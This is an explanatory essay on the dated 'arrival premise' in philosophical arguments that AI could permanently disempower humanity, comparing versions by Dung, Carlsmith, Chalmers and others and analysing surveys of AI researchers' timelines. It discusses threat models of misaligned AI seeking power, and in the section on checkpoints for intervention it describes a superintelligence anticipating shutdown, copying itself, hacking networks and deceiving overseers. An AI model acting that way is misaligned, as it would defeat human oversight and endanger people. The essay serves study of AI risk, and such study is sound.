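# The near-term arrival premise in philosophical arguments that AI will disempower humanity

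## What do philosophers claim about when dangerous AI will arrive?

Several philosophers argue that artificial intelligence (AI) may permanently disempower humanity. They expect that people will become able to build AI systems with more practical power than humans have, and that some of these systems will disempower humans while pursuing goals their makers did not intend. The argument usually relies on an arrival premise, the claim that people can or will build AI capable of disempowering humanity by some stated date, usually within decades. Writers tend to discuss this premise only briefly. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith 2021), one of the best-known statements of the argument, offers only "a few words" on it and concentrates on the steps that follow.

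The philosopher Leonard Dung published a version in 2024 that he meant to be explicit enough for critics to say exactly which step they reject. It has five premises:

1. "By 2100, humanity is capable of building AI capable of permanently disempowering humanity."
2. If humanity is capable of building such AI by 2100, someone will build it by 2100.
3. If someone builds such AI by 2100, some of it will be misaligned, which means that it does not try to do what its designers want.
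4. If misaligned AI of this power exists by 2100, some of it will try to disempower humanity permanently.
5. If such AI tries, it will succeed by 2100.

Each premise after the first builds on the one before, so anyone who accepts all five must accept that humanity will permanently lose its power by 2100. Dung also invites readers to assign probabilities to the premises. Because the argument is deductively valid, the conclusion is at least as probable as all five premises being true together. It could be more probable, since humanity could also lose its power in another way, for example if a small group deliberately released a hostile system.

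The probability of premise 1 is also close to an upper limit on the probability that AI will disempower humanity this century, because AI cannot do so unless somebody has been able to build AI that can. A reader who gives premise 1 a probability of 20 percent therefore cannot consistently give much more than 20 percent to disempowerment by AI before 2100, however likely they think the later steps are.

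### The wording of premise 1

Dung uses "permanent disempowerment" to mean any lasting condition in which humanity cannot determine its own future. He thinks extinction is the most likely form. His other example is a position like that of chimpanzees today, which survive under conditions set by humans and have almost no influence over what humans plan.

Dung uses "capable" in a strong sense, meaning that an AI would disempower humanity if it tried, much as the chess champion Magnus Carlsen would beat Dung if he tried. Dung considers a weaker sense that requires only a non-negligible chance of success, but sets it aside because he wants to explore the case that AI *will* disempower humanity.

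This choice makes premise 5 nearly a tautology, as Dung acknowledges. It also means that premise 1 has to account for everything that might stand in an AI's way, such as armies, security services and other AI systems on the human side. Carlsmith has a separate premise for the step from AI systems seeking power to AI systems getting it, and he does not treat their success as certain. Dung's first premise is therefore much stronger than Carlsmith's, although the two look alike.

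The one gap left in premise 5 is timing, since a system built in 2099 might need until 2105 to prevail. Dung replies that his reasons for premise 1 suggest such a system will be built early enough to prevail by 2100. The argument therefore works only if premise 1 comes true some years before 2100.

The phrase "humanity is capable of building" is also conditional. Humanity is an abstract entity and does not literally try to do things, so Dung explains the phrase in terms of states, companies and individuals. It means that if the key actors put enough effort into building such AI, and little enough into stopping it, they will have it by 2100. Premise 1 therefore contains one conditional inside another, because it claims that if people try to build the system, they will build one that would succeed in taking over if it tried.

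Premise 2 is that people will in fact try to build advanced AI. Dung defends it by pointing to commercial and military incentives, and to the tendency of algorithms and cheap hardware to spread until many actors could build it. A worldwide treaty that halted advanced AI research would falsify premise 2 but would not affect premise 1. A nuclear war that ended technological progress would count against premise 1, and Dung tells readers to lower their confidence in that premise according to how likely they think such a collapse is.

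An economic objection can count against the first premise of Carlsmith's argument but the second premise of Dung's. Suppose that a suitable system would cost a third of the world's yearly output. Humanity might still be capable of building it on Dung's definition, because it could do so with enough effort. But Carlsmith's first premise requires that building the system be "possible and financially feasible", and at that price it presumably would not be.

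Dung and Carlsmith each picked a year that matters to living people and then asked how probable the premise was by then, rather than taking the year from a forecast. Dung says 2100 is a compromise, because a later date would make the argument more plausible while an earlier one would make its conclusion more radical and more useful to know. He thinks that with 2100 the premise is defensible and the conclusion still concerns children born today. Carlsmith chose 2070 for a similar reason, to keep in mind that he and many of his readers should expect to live to see the claims confirmed or refuted. He adds that the main arguments do not strictly need a date.

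### How powerful would the AI have to be?

Dung distinguishes three levels of AI by their cognitive capacities, meaning mental abilities such as memory, planning, reasoning and social understanding that help an agent achieve goals. *Superintelligence* is vastly superior to humans in all or virtually all of these capacities, a gap he compares to the one between humans and dogs. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is also superior to humans in all or virtually all of them, but not vastly so, though many other writers require only that AGI match humans. *Powerful AI* (PAI) is superior to humans in some domains that give real power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.

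Every superintelligence is an AGI and every AGI is a PAI, so the probability that people can build PAI by a given year is at least as high as the probability for AGI, which is at least as high as the probability for superintelligence. If PAI is enough for disempowerment, premise 1 becomes easier to defend because it no longer requires machines that surpass people at nearly everything.

Dung holds that many kinds of PAI would be enough. He starts from the claim that humans came to dominate other mammals through superior cognitive capacities, and he expects that a being with a sufficient advantage over humans, in enough of the domains that matter, could dominate them too. He then lists other advantages of machines. Their signals travel orders of magnitude faster than those in neurons, they do not tire, they can exchange information almost continuously, and they are easy to copy. Training a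 leading model takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever can train a PAI can probably run hundreds of thousands or millions of copies at once. PAI might also speed up AI research, and people might give it control of infrastructure or weapons for efficiency.

Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) name two of these routes in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review of arguments for catastrophic risk. "Supercapability" is great skill at the tasks that help an agent gain power, whether or not the agent has general intelligence. "Supernumerosity" is a large population of merely capable systems acting together.

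None of this depends on an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves AI at an ever faster rate. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad argues against the idea that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may come close to human intelligence. Dung could accept Thorstad's conclusion and keep premise 1.

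The lower threshold admits weaker systems, which are easier to build, but it is harder to believe that they would disempower humanity. Dung took the idea of PAI from Carlsmith, who had used it for a more modest purpose, to mark a level of capability below which the worry would not arise. Carlsmith says he leaned towards a necessary condition for danger rather than a sufficient one. Some systems that meet his standard might pose little threat even in aggregate, and he doubts that any threshold is both necessary and sufficient.

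He also sees weaknesses in the comparison with other species. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, but they have never controlled the fate of mice. And an AI could beat the best individual human at a task, even by a wide margin, without beating the best human organizations equipped with the best available technology, including AI.

These points suggest that PAI gives weak support to a premise that uses "capable" in such a strong sense. They do not refute Dung, who says only that many kinds of PAI would be enough and that humanity's odds are worse against more capable systems. His own evidence on dates concerns AGI, the more capable grade. He argues from the growth of language models and a projection of future computing power that AGI will probably be feasible by 2100.

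### Five versions compared

The oldest of the five is in Chalmers (2010), *The Singularity*. Chalmers argues for superintelligence and leaves open whether the result would be good or bad, though he lists the end of the human race among the dangers. His first premise is that AI at least as intelligent as an average human will exist "before long", which he defines as within centuries. Machines more intelligent than any human would follow within decades, and machines as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse would follow within decades of those. All three steps hold only "absent defeaters", and defeaters include disasters, lack of interest and deliberate prevention, so a successful ban on AI research would not refute him.

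Chalmers supports the first step with two arguments. The first is that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it closely, and that a close emulation would behave intelligently. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to produce it much faster. Both arguments give good reasons to think human-level AI is possible, but their premises include the words "before long" without supporting them. The dates Chalmers gives are his personal estimates. He would have been surprised to see human-level AI within three decades of 2010, and he put the probability of its arrival before 2100 at over one-half. He distrusted estimates based on the growth of computing hardware because he thought the missing ingredient was the right algorithms.

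Carlsmith's version, which later philosophers usually cite by its 2022 edition, is the only one of the five that assigns a probability to a dated first premise of its own. He gives 65 percent to the claim that by 2070 it will be possible and financially feasible to build what he calls APS systems. Such a system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that confer power, makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, and understands well enough the effects of gaining or losing power over humans. AlphaGo, the program that mastered the board game Go, fails the last test because it models only the board. The threshold is therefore somewhat higher than PAI, which does not require planning. Carlsmith's evidence is a short list of other people's estimates and his own judgment. He could imagine going somewhat below 65 percent, but he considers a figure under 10 percent "weirdly confident".

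Most of Carlsmith's doubt concerns the premises other than arrival. He multiplied his 65 percent for arrival by his figures for five further premises, including 40 percent for the claim that safe systems will be much harder to build than dangerous ones that look attractive to deploy. The result was about 5 percent for existential catastrophe by this route before 2070. Had he been certain of arrival and kept the other figures, the total would have risen only to about 8 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, works from Carlsmith's 2025 restatement and still uses "by 2070". Thorstad notes that one could resist the argument by questioning whether such systems are feasible by then, but he criticizes other parts of it.

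Bales and colleagues write that humans may "soon" share the world with highly capable thinking machines, if AI companies achieve their stated aims, but none of their premises includes a date. In a footnote explaining "soon", they cite a survey of AI researchers that gave even odds of superhuman general-purpose AI by 2047, and the forecasting website Metaculus, whose users in January 2024 expected human-level AI in 2032. They also warn that long-range technological prediction is hard even for experts, perhaps especially when it concerns AI.

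Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider the longest period, a few thousand years, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025). Their argument has two premises: AI systems will become extremely powerful, and if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means having whatever capabilities it takes to threaten humanity's survival. The first premise could fail in two ways. In a "technical plateau", the science proves too hard, which would falsify Dung's premise 1. In a "cultural plateau", humanity bans the research, which would falsify his premise 2. The outcome in *AI Survival Stories* is a little narrower than Dung's. It excludes a future in which AI rules politically but leaves people a good deal of personal autonomy, while Dung's definition of disempowerment appears to include it.

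| Version | Year | Date | Capability threshold | Kind of evidence cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chalmers | 2010 | "Before long", meaning within centuries; personally, over one-half before 2100 | At least as intelligent as an average human | Arguments from brain emulation and evolution; personal judgment |
| Carlsmith | 2021 | By 2070, with probability 65% | Better than the best humans at some tasks that confer power; plans; understands power | A computing-power model, a forecasting website, an expert survey, personal judgment |
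| Dung | 2024 | By 2100 | Would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity; many kinds of PAI may qualify | Progress of language models with scale; projected computing power |
| Bales and colleagues | 2024 | "Soon", with 2047 and 2032 in a footnote | Human-level AI, and then "supercapable" or very numerous systems | An expert survey, a forecasting website, the aims of AI companies |
| Cappelen and colleagues | 2025 | Within a few thousand years | Whatever it takes to threaten humanity's survival | Progress of language models with scale; money and talent; possible self-improvement |

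A prediction that a system will arrive by some date implies that it will have arrived by every later date, but not by any earlier one. Someone who expects nothing as strong as PAI before 2085, and AGI soon afterwards, can accept Dung's premise 1 and the thousand-year claim of Cappelen and colleagues, but must reject Carlsmith's premise and think the 2047 figure wrong by about four decades. A delay of some decades is enough to refute "soon", while only a more or less permanent barrier would refute the thousand-year claim. Cappelen and colleagues therefore reply to worries that language models will run out of human text to learn from, or that larger models will not gain the ability to plan, by saying that such problems may bear more on the next few decades than on the next few millennia. But they also say that there are good reasons to expect such systems soon, and the long horizon does not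 answer objections to that claim.

The versions also differ in confidence. Dung states premise 1 without qualification, as his deductive argument requires, but he calls his case for it tentative and concludes that one should give it a significant probability. That is enough for the probabilistic reading of his argument, but not for the unqualified conclusion.

The ordinary meaning of "near-term" has shifted. Dung applied the phrase to a deadline 76 years away. According to Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, which draws on an essay by the policy researcher Helen Toner, "short" timelines once meant ten to twenty years, and "long" ones meant there was no sign of AGI arriving in the next thirty. Its current example of a long timeline comes from Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, whose median date for the full automation of remote work is 2045. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines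 go wrong*, an interview recorded in July 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord argues for considering a broad range of dates and thinks transformative AI is likely a decade away. By current usage, 2070 is remote, and establishing arrival in the 2030s would take far more evidence than Carlsmith or Dung requires.

### Terms from forecasting and machine learning

Disputes about these dates use a technical vocabulary:

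- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is a survey term for unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Carlsmith favors it as a more precise threshold, though he thinks the danger could arise below it.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL), also a survey term, is the point at which machines could completely take over every occupation.
- Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that go into training a model.
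- A scaling law is an observed regularity by which a model's prediction error falls as a power of its size, its data or its training compute.
- Algorithmic progress is improvement in method that reaches the same performance with less compute.
- Biological anchors is the researcher Ajeya Cotra's method of estimating the compute needed for transformative AI, roughly AI that changes the world as much as the industrial revolution did, by comparison with brains, lifetimes, genomes and evolution.
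- A time horizon, as the testing organization METR measures it, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate.
- A superforecaster is someone with an exceptionally strong record in forecasting tournaments.
- Deference is adopting a belief, or a probability, because a better-placed source holds it.

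## Does the argument need a date?

Someone who argues that AI threatens humanity may conclude that AI will disempower humanity at some time, that it will do so by a given year, or that people should act on the risk now. Only the conclusion about a given year strictly requires the arrival premise. The undated conclusion requires only that people will eventually build such AI. As Vinding points out in *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, a future dominated by AI need not come soon or suddenly.

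The practical conclusion, that people should act now, depends on how likely dangerous AI is to arrive while today's work can still make a difference, how long the preparations would take, and whether work done now would achieve something that later work could not. It does not follow from the undated conclusion, because people could be certain that AI will disempower humanity in 4,000 years and still sensibly leave the problem to a later generation. Nor does it require the dated one. A person who gives disempowerment this century a probability of 10 percent does not believe that it will happen, but may still want to spend a good deal on preventing it, much as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

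### An argument over thousands of years

Cappelen and colleagues defend a version of the undated argument. Their horizon is a few thousand years, so a technical plateau would have to last perhaps a hundred generations to save humanity. A delay of a century or two would not be enough, so they can treat many doubts about scaling language models as doubts about AI progress over decades rather than millennia.

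A skeptic might instead look for a barrier in principle. The capacities involved in intelligence, such as learning, reasoning and creativity, may not add up to a single quantity that a machine could have more of. In that case, the idea of a series of ever more intelligent machines may not be coherent. Cappelen and colleagues answer with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of a being that has the same thoughts as a human but computes a trillion times faster. They add that, to block the argument, a technical plateau would also have to prevent millions of merely human-level AIs from controlling weapons systems and large parts of the economy.

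The long horizon also lowers the level of power that AI must reach. In a later reply to their critics, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider relatively weak AI systems that bring about human extinction over hundreds of years. They say that this would not count as a technical plateau, because the systems would be powerful enough to cause extinction in that time. Their first premise is therefore far weaker than Dung's. Someone can accept it while thinking that current methods will fail, that the next good idea is two centuries away, and that the resulting machines will never be much cleverer than people.

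They use the premise to calculate the probability that AI will destroy humanity. In the calculation, humanity has four layers of protection: a technical plateau, a ban on research (the "cultural plateau"), AI goals that do not lead to humanity's destruction, and human oversight that detects and disables dangerous systems. The probability of destruction is the product of each layer's chance of failing, given that the earlier ones have failed. It is 6.25 percent if each layer has a 50 percent chance of working, about 66 percent if each has a 10 percent chance, and 0.01 percent if each has a 90 percent chance. A reader who gives the two plateaus together an 80 percent chance of working is left with a 20 percent chance of extremely powerful AI. To keep the overall risk below 5 percent, that reader must give goals and oversight together more than a 75 percent chance of saving humanity.

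The later layers are also more likely to fail over a longer horizon. A ban would have to last for thousands of years. Cappelen and colleagues note that no accident has influenced a technology for that long, although the Hindenburg disaster did end the development of airships. Small risks also accumulate. For example, a constant risk of 0.1 percent a year, independent between years, adds up to about 7 percent over 75 years and about 95 percent over 3,000.

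The total risk would be much smaller if safety kept improving and the yearly risk fell fast enough. Cappelen and colleagues reply that new capabilities will sometimes outpace existing safety techniques, and that over a long enough time these dangerous periods will be enough to destroy humanity. They may be right, but this is a prediction about the whole course of a technology over several millennia, and they support it mostly with general reasoning. Leaving out the date therefore makes the arrival premise easier to believe, but it also makes some of the argument's other steps harder to judge.

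A thousand-year version of the argument also loses much of what makes the conclusion matter to people now alive. Dung's conclusion concerns children born today, whereas the thousand-year conclusion could be true even if nothing happened to them, their grandchildren or anyone they will meet. Cappelen and colleagues do offer practical advice, for instance that people who expect a cultural plateau should prepare to turn AI accidents into bans. But they illustrate this advice with near dates. In their example, a safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city in 2030, nobody bans further research because the city survived, and a stronger system destroys humanity in 2040. If the dates were 3030 and 3040, the example would give today's regulators very little to do.

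A long horizon also makes AI look less exceptional. Rory Svarc objected that nation-states have conflicting goals but do not inevitably destroy one another. Cappelen and colleagues replied, in part, that nation-states also pose serious risks of extinction-level catastrophe over thousands of years. This is a fair reply to Svarc, but it gives someone deciding which danger to address first less reason to choose AI.

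The two kinds of argument can still be combined. In a commentary on *AI Survival Stories*, Dung points out that an argument like his own gives a lower bound on the risk. Estimates based on ways of surviving give an upper bound, he says, because they may miss some, such as a world in which many rival superhuman systems keep one another in check. Cappelen and colleagues accept this but doubt that they have overestimated the risk by much.

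The two estimates can be compared even though their dates differ. A catastrophe by 2100 is also a catastrophe within a few thousand years, so, if both sides mean the same outcome, a reader whose lower bound for this century exceeds their upper bound for the millennia has made a mistake. The bounds may still be far apart. Someone who arrives at a lower bound of 5 percent for this century and an upper bound of 60 percent for the next few thousand years has learned little about when most of the danger falls.

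### How the date changes the probability

The probability of the conclusion in Dung's dated argument depends on the year chosen. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that premise 1 has a probability of 0.8 by 2100 and 0.4 by 2050, and that the remaining premises jointly have a probability of 0.25 if premise 1 is true. The conclusion then has a probability of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 by 2100 and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.1 by 2050, so moving the deadline from 2100 to 2050 appears to halve the risk.

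This calculation uses the same 0.25 for both dates, which is hard to justify. The remaining premises concern whether people will build the AI, whether some of it will be misaligned, and whether it will try to take power. If dangerous AI arrives earlier, researchers have less time to learn how to align it, and governments have less time to set up institutions that could inspect or stop it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a race between the arrival of general-purpose AI and the discovery of how to make it safe. In a 2023 *Time* profile by Will Henshall, he said that AI now seemed much more likely to come first.

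Suppose, then, that the remaining premises have a joint probability of 0.35 if the AI becomes possible by 2050 and 0.15 if it becomes possible between 2050 and 2100. Each period has a 0.4 chance of being the one in which this happens. The earlier period contributes 0.4 × 0.35 = 0.14 to the risk and the later one 0.4 × 0.15 = 0.06. The total is still 0.2, but 70 percent of it now comes from arrival before 2050. The total changes if one moves the chance of arrival from one period to the other, even though premise 1 keeps its probability of 0.8 by 2100:

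| Illustrative case | Arrival by 2050 | Arrival 2050–2100 | Resulting risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly spread | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.20 |
| All early | 0.8 | 0 | 0.28 |
| All late | 0 | 0.8 | 0.12 |

Two people can therefore agree completely about premise 1 as Dung words it and still disagree by more than a factor of two about the conclusion. The same problem affects Cappelen and colleagues' argument, whose first premise has no date, because the probability that extremely powerful AI would destroy humanity depends partly on how much safety research people have done by the time it arrives.

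However, a system that arrives in 2049 has only a year to prevail before a 2050 deadline, so part of the 0.14 would belong to later decades. Delay can also raise the risk, because many more states, companies and small groups may be able to build dangerous AI in 2090 than in 2045, and a single failure could be enough to disempower humanity. Extra time lowers the risk only if people use it to improve safety faster than the ability to build such systems spreads.

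### When should preparation begin?

A government or foundation that wants to compare AI with pandemics or nuclear war needs estimates that cover the same period. It also has to decide whether to fund safety research now or wait. Later researchers will know more about the systems they are trying to make safe, and they may waste less effort on designs that nobody ends up using. Waiting a decade may do little harm if dangerous AI is a century away, but it would use up most of the available time if dangerous AI is fifteen years away.

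The AI researcher Andrew Ng once compared worrying about superhuman AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Russell, in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), replied that the right time to worry about a serious problem depends on both when it will occur and how long it will take to prepare and implement a solution. If astronomers detected a large asteroid on course to hit the Earth in 2069, people would start work on a solution at once rather than wait until 2068, because no one could say in advance how long the work would take. Russell also thinks the Mars comparison misdescribes the situation, since companies and governments are already spending heavily on more capable AI. In his view, their efforts are more like a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there.

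The latest sensible year to start preparing is the year dangerous AI arrives minus the number of years preparation takes. If it arrives in 2100 and preparation takes eighty years, people should have started in 2020. An arrival in 2050 that takes ten years to prepare for is less urgent, even though it comes sooner, because people can wait until 2040 to start.

Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible* contains another version of the comparison, which Henshall retells. A superior alien civilization emails humanity: "Be warned: we shall arrive in 30–50 years." Humanity automatically replies that it is out of the office and will respond when it gets back.

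These comparisons are a good answer to anyone who thinks an event several decades away is too distant to worry about, but they give much less support to an argument with no date, because both include one. The aliens give a window of twenty years, and astronomers can calculate the asteroid's path. If the email had announced a visit at some time in the next five thousand years, the automatic reply would look less foolish. The aliens and the asteroid are also certain to arrive, whereas people who disagree about AI often disagree about whether anything comparable is coming.

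The economist Robin Hanson raises a further difficulty in *Russell's Human Compatible*. Russell wants AI researchers to give up the standard approach, in which a machine optimizes a fixed objective, and to rebuild the foundations of their field. Hanson objects that Russell has not come close to justifying so large a demand, because people do not know even the rough outlines of distant AI. An early start has little value if nobody can tell which preparations will be useful. The strength of this objection depends on when dangerous AI will arrive. It is strongest if dangerous AI is far away and will look very different from present systems, and it weakens as the systems people can study come to resemble the ones they fear.

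### Chances to stop along the way

Another reason for waiting is that humanity may have many later chances to intervene. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, call this the "checkpoints for intervention" argument and reconstruct it from popular writing. They take its shortest form from the psychologist Steven Pinker, who says the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful and tamperproof computer is not to build one. The researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors wrote in 2023 that a superintelligence would at first need people to supply energy and computer chips, and so would have a reason to keep them alive. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, suggested in 2016 that people would notice an AI trying to kill them and turn the computers off.

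The argument is that a superintelligent AI could threaten humanity only if people built it, gave up control of the resources it depends on, automated the whole economy, gave it access to weapons of mass destruction, and failed to shut it down. People can intervene at each step, so humanity can prevent the catastrophe by making the right decisions.

Swoboda and colleagues reply by separating the checkpoints before a superintelligence exists from those after. They put little trust in the later ones, because a superintelligence could earn money on financial markets, break into military networks, and persuade or deceive the people in charge. It would also expect an attempt to shut it down and could copy itself to many places beforehand.

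This reply is persuasive for superintelligence, but less so for the weaker systems that Dung calls PAI. A system that is excellent at hacking but poor at planning might well fail to protect itself. Under Dung's definitions, whether a system can protect itself already matters at premise 1, because a system that people could reliably switch off would not be "capable" in his strong sense and so would not satisfy that premise. Following Pinker's advice not to build the machine would instead make premise 2 false.

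Swoboda and colleagues find the checkpoint before construction more promising, but they think it requires two things that people can't take for granted. Developers would have to recognize that they were about to build something dangerous, although new abilities are hard to predict and researchers understand little of how their models work inside. And everyone able to build it would have to agree not to. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, and no leading laboratory joined. Swoboda and colleagues infer that the laboratories are unlikely to act responsibly when much more money is involved. The episode is only modest evidence for that, because the letter was a request for companies to stop voluntarily before any disaster, and governments might behave differently after a serious accident. Even so, the checkpoints argument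 establishes only that humanity could stop, which leaves open whether it would.

The checkpoints may also become harder to use over time. Cappelen and colleagues describe "points of no return", which arise because AI becomes harder to give up as people build it into their economies and private lives. In her commentary on their paper, Kate Vredenburgh adds that if the risk builds up gradually, no single year of development will look alarming enough to justify a ban. Cappelen and colleagues agree that this is a serious political problem, but reply that each year's development should count as more dangerous than it looks, because it makes further development more likely. They add that the accumulated risk will at some point pass any reasonable limit, even if nobody can tell when. This gives people a reason to act early without naming a year, but it doesn't settle how early, which depends on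 how fast the risk is growing.

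## What do surveys of AI researchers show?

Philosophers often take their date for advanced AI from a survey of experts, as Bales and colleagues did with 2047. Surveys are the most direct way to learn what people who work on AI expect, but a single year summarizes those expectations poorly. In the survey behind the 2047 figure, the date by which advanced AI has a 50% chance of arriving is before 2050 or after 2100, depending on how the question was worded.

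### An early survey by two philosophers

In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom surveyed four groups for *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016): participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, participants in two conferences on artificial general intelligence, members of the Greek association for AI, and the 100 most-cited living authors in the field. They invited 549 people, and 170 replied.

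Müller and Bostrom counted a machine as high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) if it could do most human jobs at least as well as an ordinary person. Later surveys set a higher bar, requiring machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people. Müller and Bostrom asked by what year HLMI would have a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of existing, assuming that science continued without major disruption. The median answers were 2022, 2040 and 2075. The mean for 50 percent was 2081, because the form accepted any year up to 5000 and some very late answers raised the average. These figures exclude respondents who answered "never", of whom there were seven for the 50 percent question and 28 for the 90 percent question.

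The overall median of 2040 depends heavily on participants in the conferences on artificial general intelligence, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies. Their median was also 2040, while the medians of the other three groups were 2048, 2050 and 2050. People who attend such conferences tend to think general AI is worth pursuing now, so one would expect them to give early dates.

Some skeptics also refused to take part, including the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, who called the questionnaire biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom pressed 28 people who had not replied and got three more answers. These gave no sign that the missing respondents expected later dates, but three answers are too few to rule this out. Müller and Bostrom wrote that they wanted to "gauge the perception" of experts, not to make well-founded predictions. They still thought the results were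 reason enough to study the effects of superintelligence before it is too late.

Participants at a 2006 conference at Dartmouth College were far more doubtful than Müller and Bostrom's respondents a few years later. When 123 of them were asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence, 41 percent chose "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent chose "never". The question was more demanding than Müller and Bostrom's, but the contrast suggests that survey results can depend as much on who is asked as on what those people know.

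### The surveys of 2022 and 2023

The 2047 figure comes from *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, which Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues published in October 2025 using answers collected in 2022 and 2023. They avoided some of the earlier problems by writing to everyone they could reach who had recently published at leading AI venues. In October 2023 they invited about 20,000 researchers who had published at any of six venues the year before, offering each $50 to take part. They received 2,778 responses, or 15 percent of those with a working address. The 2022 survey covered only two of the venues and received 738 responses, a rate of 17 percent.

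With a response rate of 15 percent, the sample could be biased, so Grace and colleagues looked up public information on samples of people who had and had not responded. Researchers with at least 1,000 citations were 69 percent as likely to respond as the average invitee, but citation counts had no significant effect on forecasts of HLMI. People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates were also somewhat less likely to respond, and they expected HLMI about eleven years earlier than everyone else, so a representative sample might have given a slightly earlier date. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, written by Katja Grace, about 95 percent of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people can have quit because they objected to the questions.

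Only 7.6 percent of respondents had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI would arrive, so enthusiasts or alarmists are unlikely to have produced the result. Most of the answers came from people who know the technology well but had not studied the question. They typically spent about sixteen minutes on the whole survey.

Grace and colleagues asked some respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, and others about full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. They told both groups to consider whether such machines were feasible, not whether anyone would adopt them, and to ignore work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

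Respondents to the 2023 survey gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 10 percent chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50 percent chance by 2047. In the 2022 survey, those dates were 2029 and 2060. The 2023 respondents gave full automation of labor (FAOL) a 10 percent chance by 2037 and a 50 percent chance by 2116, compared with 2050 and 2164 in the 2022 survey.

### How thousands of answers become one year

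Grace and colleagues did not calculate the 2047 forecast by taking the median of their respondents' dates, though people often call it the median forecast. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, does so too.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 percent chance by 2030, 50 percent by 2045 and 90 percent by 2080. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points to estimate that person's probability for every other year. They then averaged the curves at each year, and the average reaches 50 percent in 2047.

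Researchers can disagree widely and still produce an average forecast of 50 percent. For example, the average is 50 percent if one researcher gives HLMI a 90 percent chance by 2047 and another gives it 10 percent. The survey answers showed a similar split, especially for FAOL. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data and found that the FAOL answers for 2080 and 2100 form two large clusters, one near zero and one near certainty.

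Adamczewski also took the median probability for each year instead of the mean. The median gives later dates for low probabilities and earlier dates for high ones, because it ignores how extreme the outlying answers are. He could not say which method was better, and had very low confidence that the median was an improvement. The choice of curve matters less. Gamma curves usually cannot pass through all three of a person's points, and in one case the curve turned a 90 percent forecast into 99.98 percent, but replacing them with curves that fit exactly barely changed the overall result.

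### Tasks and occupations

The 69-year gap between the HLMI and FAOL dates is hard to explain. An occupation is, more or less, a collection of tasks. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should also be able to do every job, so FAOL should be at least as likely as HLMI by any given year. The respondents' answers imply that FAOL is less likely, and the gap was also more than sixty years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The 2023 dates for automating the work of surgeons and of AI researchers also fall after the HLMI date.

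Grace and colleagues do not know the reason for the gap, but they mention some differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain part of the gap, but it could explain most of the gap only if respondents thought a major disruption very likely. Just before answering the FAOL question, respondents had estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that the phrase "every task" does not bring to mind. Respondents may also believe that a job involves more than its separate tasks.

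The inconsistency shows that at least one of the dates is a bad guide, but not which one. One could argue for the later date because people had thought about concrete cases before they gave it. Another question in the survey weakly supports the earlier date. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area of AI had moved toward human-level performance since they entered it, and extended that rate in a straight line. The median area would reach human level in 19 years, close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. The support is weak because one area can reach human level long before machines can do everything.

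Most people who cite the survey mention only the earlier date. Adamczewski found that reports of the HLMI result were far more common than reports of the FAOL result, although Grace and colleagues give the two equal prominence. Bales and colleagues also mention only the HLMI date, and their use of "soon" would have been much harder to defend if they had included the FAOL date of 2116.

### Years and probabilities

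Grace and colleagues also varied the form of the question. They gave half of the respondents three probabilities and asked in what year HLMI would become that likely, and gave the other half three periods, such as the next 10, 20 and 40 years, and asked for the probability of HLMI within each. The group that supplied years put a 50 percent chance of HLMI 17 years away, in 2040, while the group that supplied probabilities put it 34 years away, in 2057. A person with settled beliefs would give matching answers to both forms of the question. The published figure of 2047 combines the two groups' answers.

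The raw answers that Adamczewski lists show the same effect without any curves. In one group, the typical respondent gave HLMI a 50 percent chance of arriving within 20 years. In the other, the typical respondent gave it a 30 percent chance within 20 years and a 50 percent chance within 40. Since Grace and colleagues assigned people to the groups at random, a difference in expertise cannot explain this. Many respondents probably had no definite date in mind and built their answers from the numbers in the question.

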